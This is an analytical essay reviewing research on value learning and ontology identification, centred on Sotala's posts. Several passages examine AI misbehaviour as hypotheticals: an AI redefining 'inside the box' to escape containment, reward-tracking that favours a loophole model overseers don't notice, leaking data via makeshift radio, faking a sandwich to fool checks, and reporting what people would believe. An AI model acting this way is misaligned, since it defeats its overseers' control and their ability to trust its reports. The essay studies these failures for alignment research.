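where *h* is the history of an animal with reward function *r* in some environment, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over the environments it might face. The animal then learns which concepts go with reward. The new idea in the paper is that the brain may record the result, at least in part, as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept.

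If affect carries value in this way, it should change with circumstances and spread backwards from an event to whatever leads up to it. There is some evidence for both. Rats usually dislike intense salt, but they like it when they are short of salt. A person who fears snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, and then become anxious about any situation where someone might invite them to go.

One difficulty is that the brain handles liking and wanting by different processes, and people can want things they don't like. Sotala bases his definition on liking, since wanting without liking is close to compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Basing it on liking seems to be more a judgement about which motives should count than a finding about where the brain keeps its value function, since a value function is supposed to guide choices and wanting does that too.

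If the definition is right, an AI that learns values should look for what motivates people's choices. It would work out what a particular person finds rewarding, from food to moral approval, and map the feelings that person attaches to different concepts. It could then use this map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living with it, and so how they would come to value it. When a person's values conflict, the AI would try to predict how they would reason through the conflict. Unlike in the third post, the AI predicts a person's rewards instead of consulting its own.

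A drug that made everyone blissful might score very well on that estimate. Sotala's safeguard, partly inspired by Paul Christiano, is that the AI must also judge its own actions by the person's existing values. It may not rewrite the person's brain if that would go against those values. But Sotala also suggests that when a conflict could resolve in several ways, the AI might nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided their existing values allow it. People's existing values could be unclear about a new method of persuasion, in which case the safeguard would depend on the extrapolation it was meant to check.

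Sotala admits that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, although he criticised utility functions for handling such conflicts badly.

### Many new dimensions at once

In a comment on the first post, orthonormal argued that while Flatland gained one dimension, an AI with superhuman engineering ability would gain "incredibly many". It would have to decide how our values apply to things that only nanotechnology makes possible, or to ways of manipulating human minds that we can't conceive of. When it then searched for the best action, it might well pick an edge case that its version of our values rates highly but that we would reject if we understood it.

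The number of ways to extend a concept grows very quickly as an AI discovers new features. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* explains that in machine learning, a concept is a rule that includes or excludes examples, and there are far more possible rules than things. If things have three yes-or-no features, there are 8 kinds. Suppose an AI knows how people classify all 8, then discovers a fourth feature that was "no" in every earlier case. There are now 8 new kinds and 2⁸ = 256 ways to extend the concept to them. Two new features make 24 new kinds and about 17 million ways, and three make 56 new kinds and about 70 quadrillion. Most of these extensions would be too strange for anyone to consider, but the AI needs a way to rule them out, and orthonormal knew of no method that excluded the dangerous edge cases.

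Sotala replied, with low confidence, that a well-designed AI could extend its old values by essentially the same process that people use. He also doubted that there is always one right answer. He argued that if our current values don't settle how to deal with nanotechnology, many answers are "equally good pretty much by definition".

This is correct when our values really do leave a question open, but the AI can't easily tell when they do. In Flatland, the examples left the height of the forbidden region open, yet one of the answers could be fatal. What the AI has learned about our values may likewise leave open a question that the values themselves settle. People may also have no opinion about something only because they have never imagined it, and object as soon as they see it. And they might care about making an open choice themselves rather than having an AI make it for them. Sotala's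 argument applies only to the cases that remain, which could include very little of what worried orthonormal.

People might not be able to check the AI's answer either. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (Del Rivo, 2024) compares an AI that thinks in terms of exotic physics to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500. Such an AI could also mislead people easily.

### What the old values have to supply

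Jacob Cannell accepted the method for the sake of argument but pointed out that it moves the difficulty to the beginning. If an AI judges every new concept by its old values, its builders have to write those values in terms of a poor early world-model, and the values still have to be right when the AI becomes superintelligent. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem. Cannell added that the AI should be rewarded for believing, from what it observes, that something good has happened, and not for merely imagining it, though the two are tricky to tell apart inside an AI's mind.

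Sotala had two tentative ideas for giving an AI its starting values. One was a kind of childhood, in which people give the AI feedback while slowly increasing its intelligence. A sudden jump in ability would not leave enough time for this. The AI might also end up with its programmers' particular values. The other idea was to train the AI to predict a large collection of human moral judgements. People disagree, but he thought the AI might learn to be confident only where nearly everyone agrees. When Cannell asked how scores for sentences would become goals about the real world, Sotala said he hadn't really thought about that part.

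In a comment under the third post, Sotala noted that reward doesn't explain every concept. The brain also seems to build models of its surroundings without any reward, and curiosity leads people to look for concepts that summarise what they have seen. He thought rewards still influence what people are curious about. Another commenter argued that most concepts form simply because brain cells that are active together become connected.

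If so, choosing the version of a concept that brings the most reward could be the wrong way to extend it. This is especially worrying for the concept "person". People have often defined it to suit themselves, and an AI that redefined it by what its existing values made rewarding could do the same to some new kind of being. Sotala can answer that "rewarding" includes abstract values such as rights, but whose rights matter depends on who counts as a person, which is what the AI is trying to decide.

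### Does the world limit which concepts there are?

An AI has fewer ways to go wrong if the world has only a limited set of useful concepts. Wentworth (2021) suggests in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that the set is limited. A gas in a box contains an enormous number of moving particles, but chaotic motion soon wipes out almost all information about where each of them started. Only a short summary lasts, consisting of the energy, the number of particles and the volume. Wentworth claims that most physical systems have short summaries containing everything relevant to distant things, that human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. He calls these summaries natural abstractions.

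In the comments, Sotala wrote that he had earlier pursued a very similar idea, but that concepts seemed to him to depend heavily on the task. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. The island is sometimes imaginary, so it can't be an emergency refuge, as some anthropologists thought. The navigators had great difficulty understanding what Western maps represent. They and Western sailors cross the same kind of sea, but with different tools and different concepts of where they are.

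Wentworth agreed that values affect which concepts a mind uses. An alien who observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he thought the abstractions available to a mind exist independently of its values. He also thought they are roughly discrete, so no natural abstraction is only slightly different from "tree". If he is right, we could define human concepts precisely without a detailed model of human values.

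A third commenter doubted that concepts are discrete. If you compress a picture of a dog to 100 colours with as little error as possible, the best palette will shift slightly when you measure error differently, use another method or photograph the dog from another angle. The commenter asked why concepts wouldn't shift in the same way. Wentworth answered that such differences are slight. Different programs may find six clusters, or three, or two, in the same scatter of points, but they won't find a continuous range of groupings in between. This is a good answer about which clusters exist, but it helps much less with where each one ends, which is where orthonormal's edge cases lie.

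Sotala and Wentworth also disagreed about aircraft. Wentworth thought the natural concept of owning land had never changed, and that people had just defined it badly and had to correct the definition. The "immediate reaches" that Douglas's opinion left to landowners fit this reading, since people have always needed the space just above their land. But Douglas rejected ownership up to the heavens because it would clog the airways and give private owners something that belonged to the public. That reason depends on the value of flying, which wasn't part of any concept of land before planes existed, so Sotala's reading is better here.

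In the first post, Sotala hypothesized that very different learners converge on the same concepts. His view of concepts as tools also limits this hypothesis to learners with the same task. If a creature's rewards determine its tasks, an AI with different rewards won't learn our concepts from similar data alone. In his reply to Wentworth, Sotala concluded that to find out which concepts come naturally to people, we have to study what people innately value and how they acquire further values.

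## Which picture of the world should an AI's goals refer to?

The Flatlanders' square still existed after they discovered height, but a new theory can also do away with the things a goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Its builders then replace its classical picture of the world with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can then no longer use its goal to judge which situations are good. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, and pointed out that the agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis.

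An agent avoids the crisis if its goal refers only to its own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, because it tries only to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

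### Translating the goal

De Blanc proposed to translate the goal instead. Suppose the programmers have given every state *t* in the old ontology a utility U(t). De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each state *s* in the new ontology to one or more old states, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The utility of a new state is then an average over the old states:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t)

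To find φ, he pairs it with a second map that goes from old to new, and adjusts the two until each model can approximately reproduce the other's predictions. If you translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict an action's effect, and translate the result back, you should get something close to the new model's own prediction. This should hold for every action and in both directions. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

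De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a four-square corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the maps ten times from random starting points. The best result matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end.

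If the agent's goal had been the old third square, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That is sensible if the agent wanted to be one step from the end, but not if it wanted to be two steps from the square beside the left-hand wall, where there happened to be a door. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the reason for the goal. In Sotala's account of the airspace case, by contrast, the outcome depends on the reasons.

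De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover Flatlanders who learn to move upwards. He suggested finding out how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes, which is roughly what Sotala tries to do.

Researchers also call this the ontology identification problem. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, credits de Blanc with introducing it. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then develops a nuclear model of physics that contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no fundamental carbon atoms. It might find no carbon in this model, and so be indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely.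 Its actions would then depend on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist. Ideally it would recognize nuclei with six protons as carbon, but Soares knew of no general method for this.

Soares's report came out on 29 January 2015, less than three months before Sotala's first post, according to *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked. So the series was not the first to raise the problem. Sotala's third and fourth posts use neither of the two names and don't mention de Blanc, although their main example is an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics. Sotala wrote that he was fairly sure he had heard the scenario before but couldn't find a citation.

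### The physicist at the window

In Sotala's version, people teach an AI to stay in a box, using examples that make sense in classical physics. The AI then learns quantum mechanics, in which location is not a fundamental or well-defined property. It might conclude that "inside the box" no longer means anything and that it is free to leave.

Sotala compares the AI to a physicist on the sixth floor who learns the same theory. Most physicists do not decide that they can safely jump out of the window. Quantum concepts help a physicist make discoveries, gain status and pay the rent, but classical concepts are much better for staying healthy and seeing friends. Redefining location would change only the physicist's map of the world, and a physicist who jumped would still hit the ground. The fall would hurt under any theory, and the broken bones would get in the way of everything else the physicist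 wanted to do.

This explains the physicist's behaviour well, but the AI doesn't face the same consequences. Gravity will hurt a physicist who acts on a bad definition of location, while an AI that acts on a bad definition of "inside the box" gets out and may be better off for it. Sotala saw that the AI would need some other reason to keep the old meaning. He wanted it to regard leaving by redefinition as self-delusion that would not achieve what it really cared about, but he had not worked out a rigorous way to make it do so.

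### One true model or many?

In the fourth post, Sotala questions the example's assumption that an AI which learns quantum mechanics will discard its classical model because the quantum one is more real. He traces this assumption to AIXI, which considers every program that could have produced its observations and favours the simplest, regardless of how long it takes to run. An agent like that would try to derive everything, including people and boxes, from quantum mechanics. Sotala says that "no sane design" for a real AI would do so. A real AI would have several models at different scales and use whichever suited the situation.

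Soares had already suggested that goals might belong at a higher level than atoms, since people seldom think about their surroundings atom by atom. He had also called for research on world-models with several levels. The page *Ontology identification*, which existed by February 2016, gives the example of an agent that thinks about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It says that nobody had yet proposed a formal way to reason with a multi-level model, even given unlimited computing power. Sotala adds reward as a criterion for choosing between the levels.

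The same page illustrates what can go wrong if an agent has only its old ontology, using a version of AIXI that can believe only in universes made of classical atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that it lives inside an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. If its goal is to make diamonds, it will try to affect the imaginary universe outside the computer, where it thinks the real carbon is. Sotala's AI avoids this because it can accept quantum mechanics and still use classical concepts for its goals.

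The approach works less well when the old model was plainly wrong. Rao Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that the problem is a family of problems of varying difficulty. Replacing atoms with smaller particles changes the level of detail, and some law usually connects the old categories with the new. But a program might also have the goal of finding someone's sister and then learn that there is no sister. Or it might believe that witches cause disease and then discover bacteria, in which case no part of the new theory corresponds to witches. Sotala's AI can keep using classical physics because it remains an excellent approximation for boxes, but a theory of witches provides no similar approximation.

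### World-models as tools

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent judges a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) in a state *s* by the reward R that it expects:

E[R | s, π]

Sotala adds the world-model *m* that the agent is using:

E[R | s, π, m]

The model an agent uses matters in three ways. It affects what the agent can predict; a model of social life, for example, is useless for predicting the orbits of planets. It takes time and computing power to run. And it changes what the agent does next, because the agent acts on its beliefs.

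Sotala's example is an AI that predicts how someone will respond so that it can please them. A simple psychological model takes one second and is right 80% of the time, while a detailed one takes five seconds and is right 95% of the time. Suppose, to add some invented payoffs, that a right answer is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 10, and each second of waiting costs *c*. Then the expected scores are:

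simple model: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 − c = 6 − c

detailed model: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 5c = 9 − 5c

If the penalty for each second of waiting is 0.5 points, the detailed model scores higher, 6.5 to 5.5. If the penalty is 1 point, the simple model scores higher, 5 to 4, although it makes four times as many mistakes. Which model is better also depends on how bad a mistake is. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 100 points, the detailed model would be better unless the penalty for each second were more than about 4 points.

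So an AI can have good reason to use a model it knows is less accurate. But this calculation assumes the accuracy of both models is known, whereas a real agent has to estimate it using some model. Sotala noticed that this is circular, because whether the agent switches models depends on whether its current model predicts that switching would be better. An agent could get stuck with a model that always predicts that keeping it is best. Sotala compares this to people who explain everything in terms of its smallest parts and people who reject such explanations, since each side may find the other obviously crazy.

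His remedy is a simple mechanism, outside all the models, that records how much reward the agent has received when using each model in each kind of situation. It then favours the models that have done best so far. Because it only tracks rewards, it doesn't need a theory about which model is right.

Sotala thinks the human brain may contain something like this. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, receive competing "bids" for actions from other regions. They block every bid by default and release the ones they select. If an action turns out better than expected, the basal ganglia strengthen the connections behind that bid. There are signs that they also select between thoughts, so they might learn which world-model to use in the same way. Sotala calls this very speculative and had seen no paper with evidence that the basal ganglia learn to choose between world-models.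 He notes that it would fit people's tendency to have thoughts they find rewarding, such as when they stop an inquiry once they like the answer. This mildly supports his theory of the brain, but it is a bad sign for the proposal, because a mechanism that makes people prefer comfortable beliefs could do the same to an AI.

### Predicting with one model and judging with another

A commenter objected that the AI would stick to classical physics only because quantum calculations take so much computing power. If it had a quantum computer and could run both models equally fast, it would plan with the more general quantum model, even if its goals were still in classical terms. It would then need a mapping from quantum states to "inside the box" or "outside the box". The commenter thought that, whichever mapping was used, the AI might find a way to act outside the box according to some other, equally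 reasonable mapping. A good enough mapping should be possible in practice, but not one that simply maximises the probability of being inside, because the AI would then move to the middle of the box and cool itself down.

The objection is sound. It distinguishes the model an agent uses to predict what its actions will do from the concepts it uses to judge the results. Sotala treats these as one thing, but they can come from different ontologies, as in De Blanc's agent, which predicts with the new ontology and judges with the old. Predicting with the new ontology is also safer than reasoning about location in purely classical terms, because an old model may have no concept of some of the ways out of a box. Soares recounts an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on its circuit board as a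 makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby machines. An AI whose model of its box included walls and doors but not radio waves could leak information through the wall and honestly report that it had stayed inside.

Another commenter suggested adapting a test from numerical mathematics, where people check a calculation by repeating it at a finer resolution. The AI would solve a problem with several models of increasing detail and see whether the answer changed. If two neighbouring models disagreed, it would try to improve its understanding before acting. The essay *What’s a good ontology?* (July 2015) also calls for research on when a model's answer stays the same as the number of variables changes. In the box example, the AI could refuse any action that counted as staying inside under one model and leaving under another. This would close some leaks, but not those that all its models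 miss.

### Does selecting models by reward protect the rule?

Sotala expects the AI to keep its classical concept of the box because thinking in classical terms "has always given it the most reward". That is true only while no other way of thinking earns more reward. Suppose the AI earns 1 point for every hour that its overseers believe it is in the box, and 5 points for every hour of work it does there. With outside computers, it could do work worth 8 points an hour. If it finds a model in which using those computers doesn't count as leaving the box, and the overseers don't notice, it will earn 9 points an hour instead of 6. A mechanism that tracks past rewards will then come to favour the model with the loophole.

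Keeping score also requires failures to learn from. An AI can try a poor model of someone's taste in jokes many times with little harm, but if the box is meant to contain a dangerous AI, even a single escape may be unacceptable. Until an escape happened, the record would contain no evidence about which models lead to one.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss a milder case of the same difficulty in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). In their example, people train an AI to put a sandwich in a room, and they check the result with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. The AI could place a rock of the right weight on the scale, hold a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and trick the person into pressing the button. The training data don't distinguish this from success. If the AI forms its concepts by grouping situations with the same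 reward, as Sotala proposes, the sandwich and the fake will fall under the same concept.

Taylor and colleagues suggest grouping situations by what the AI would observe next if it took various actions. This distinguishes the sandwich from the fake, because moving the camera would expose the picture. The method could still fail if the AI fed itself a complete virtual reality, where every later observation would match those of a real sandwich. They therefore consider looking at the past as well, since just before entering the virtual reality the AI could still have seen that there was no sandwich. They say the idea needs much more work, but it directly addresses the weakness in Sotala's proposal.

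Sotala said that rewards would have to depend partly on the AI's models, not only on its senses, so that it would not simply cheat. If so, the protection comes from whatever makes the AI's reward depend on really being in the box. Selecting models by reward can preserve such a goal only after something else has created it.

### Later work on the same problem

Several later projects resemble the series, but that is only weak evidence that it influenced them. Soares cites Sotala's workshop paper as a source on how people learn concepts from few examples, but both Soares's paper and the workshop paper predate the series. Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Pärnpuu cite Sotala. Pärnpuu does cite a 2011 LessWrong post by Armstrong on "AI ontology crises", so Armstrong was working on the subject well before the series. The only clear continuation of the series is Sotala's 2016 paper on human values.

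In his later work on concept extrapolation, Armstrong shares Sotala's aim of carrying a goal over into a new view of the world. In his 2022 AXRP interview, he places all such changes of view on a continuum, from deciding whether a repainted car is still a car to adopting a new physics. An old concept may have one natural successor or several. Temperature once meant how hot or cold something feels, and its successors include both a quantity in physics and the feeling itself.

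Armstrong adds that an AI should generate several candidate goals when a concept breaks down, whereas Sotala's would pick the one that best serves its existing values. Armstrong's group built a test in which an AI learns from photographs of people, with "happy" written across those who are smiling and "sad" across the others. The AI is then given photographs in which the face and the word disagree, and has to produce more than one account of what its reward might have been for. Armstrong noticed that training pictures contain hundreds of features that could serve as the goal, down to the curve on one side of a digit. The new, unlabelled pictures show which of these features can vary separately, and so which candidate goals are worth considering.

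He also believes, though he has not proved it, that the right candidate will usually be easy to find. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that fits best is always that it should produce such videos. But once it has a good model of the world, "make actual people happy" should fit nearly as well, and much better than anything about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says that whether this holds for very powerful AIs is more a question for experiments than for theory.

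The Alignment Research Center took up a related question in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. People want it to tell them whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has tampered with the cameras. The hard case, ontology identification, arises when the AI's world-model describes the vault in terms of atoms, or something stranger, and has no entry for diamonds. The report and Sotala's series both express the hope that human concepts can be found inside an alien model. The report also explains precisely why training might fail. An AI that reports what it knows and one that reports what people would believe give the same answers whenever people can check correctly, so rewarding answers that people approve of can't separate the two. When people are mistaken, those rewards favour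 the AI that reports what people would believe.

People also disagree about how much such a method has to settle. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one side holds that no safety guarantee is possible unless there is a true boundary between diamonds and everything else. A possible answer is that the boundary need not cover every case. The method could leave open whether a diamond is still there after someone has taken it apart and reassembled it molecule by molecule. This seems right for a guard, which can raise the alarm in unclear cases.

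In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell made part of the idea of natural abstractions precise by proving when one observer's concepts must translate into another's. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂. The first observer's model has a hidden variable M such that anyone who knows M learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The second observer's model has a variable R that can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Then M determines R, because for a given M, the values of R worked out from X₁ and from X₂ are independent but always equal, which is possible only if they don't vary. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent, and show that if the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

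The temperature of a gas is roughly such a variable, since one can measure it in either half of the container. De Blanc's agent may therefore be able to find temperature again in a new physics. Unlike Sotala's argument, which starts from what concepts are for, this result needs no assumption about rewards. But it requires the two observers to make the same predictions, and an AI adopts quantum mechanics because it predicts better than the old theory. The two theories nearly agree about something as large as a lead box, so the AI could probably still work out where its hardware is. However, two observers can agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether the AI has left the box when a copy of its program runs next door.
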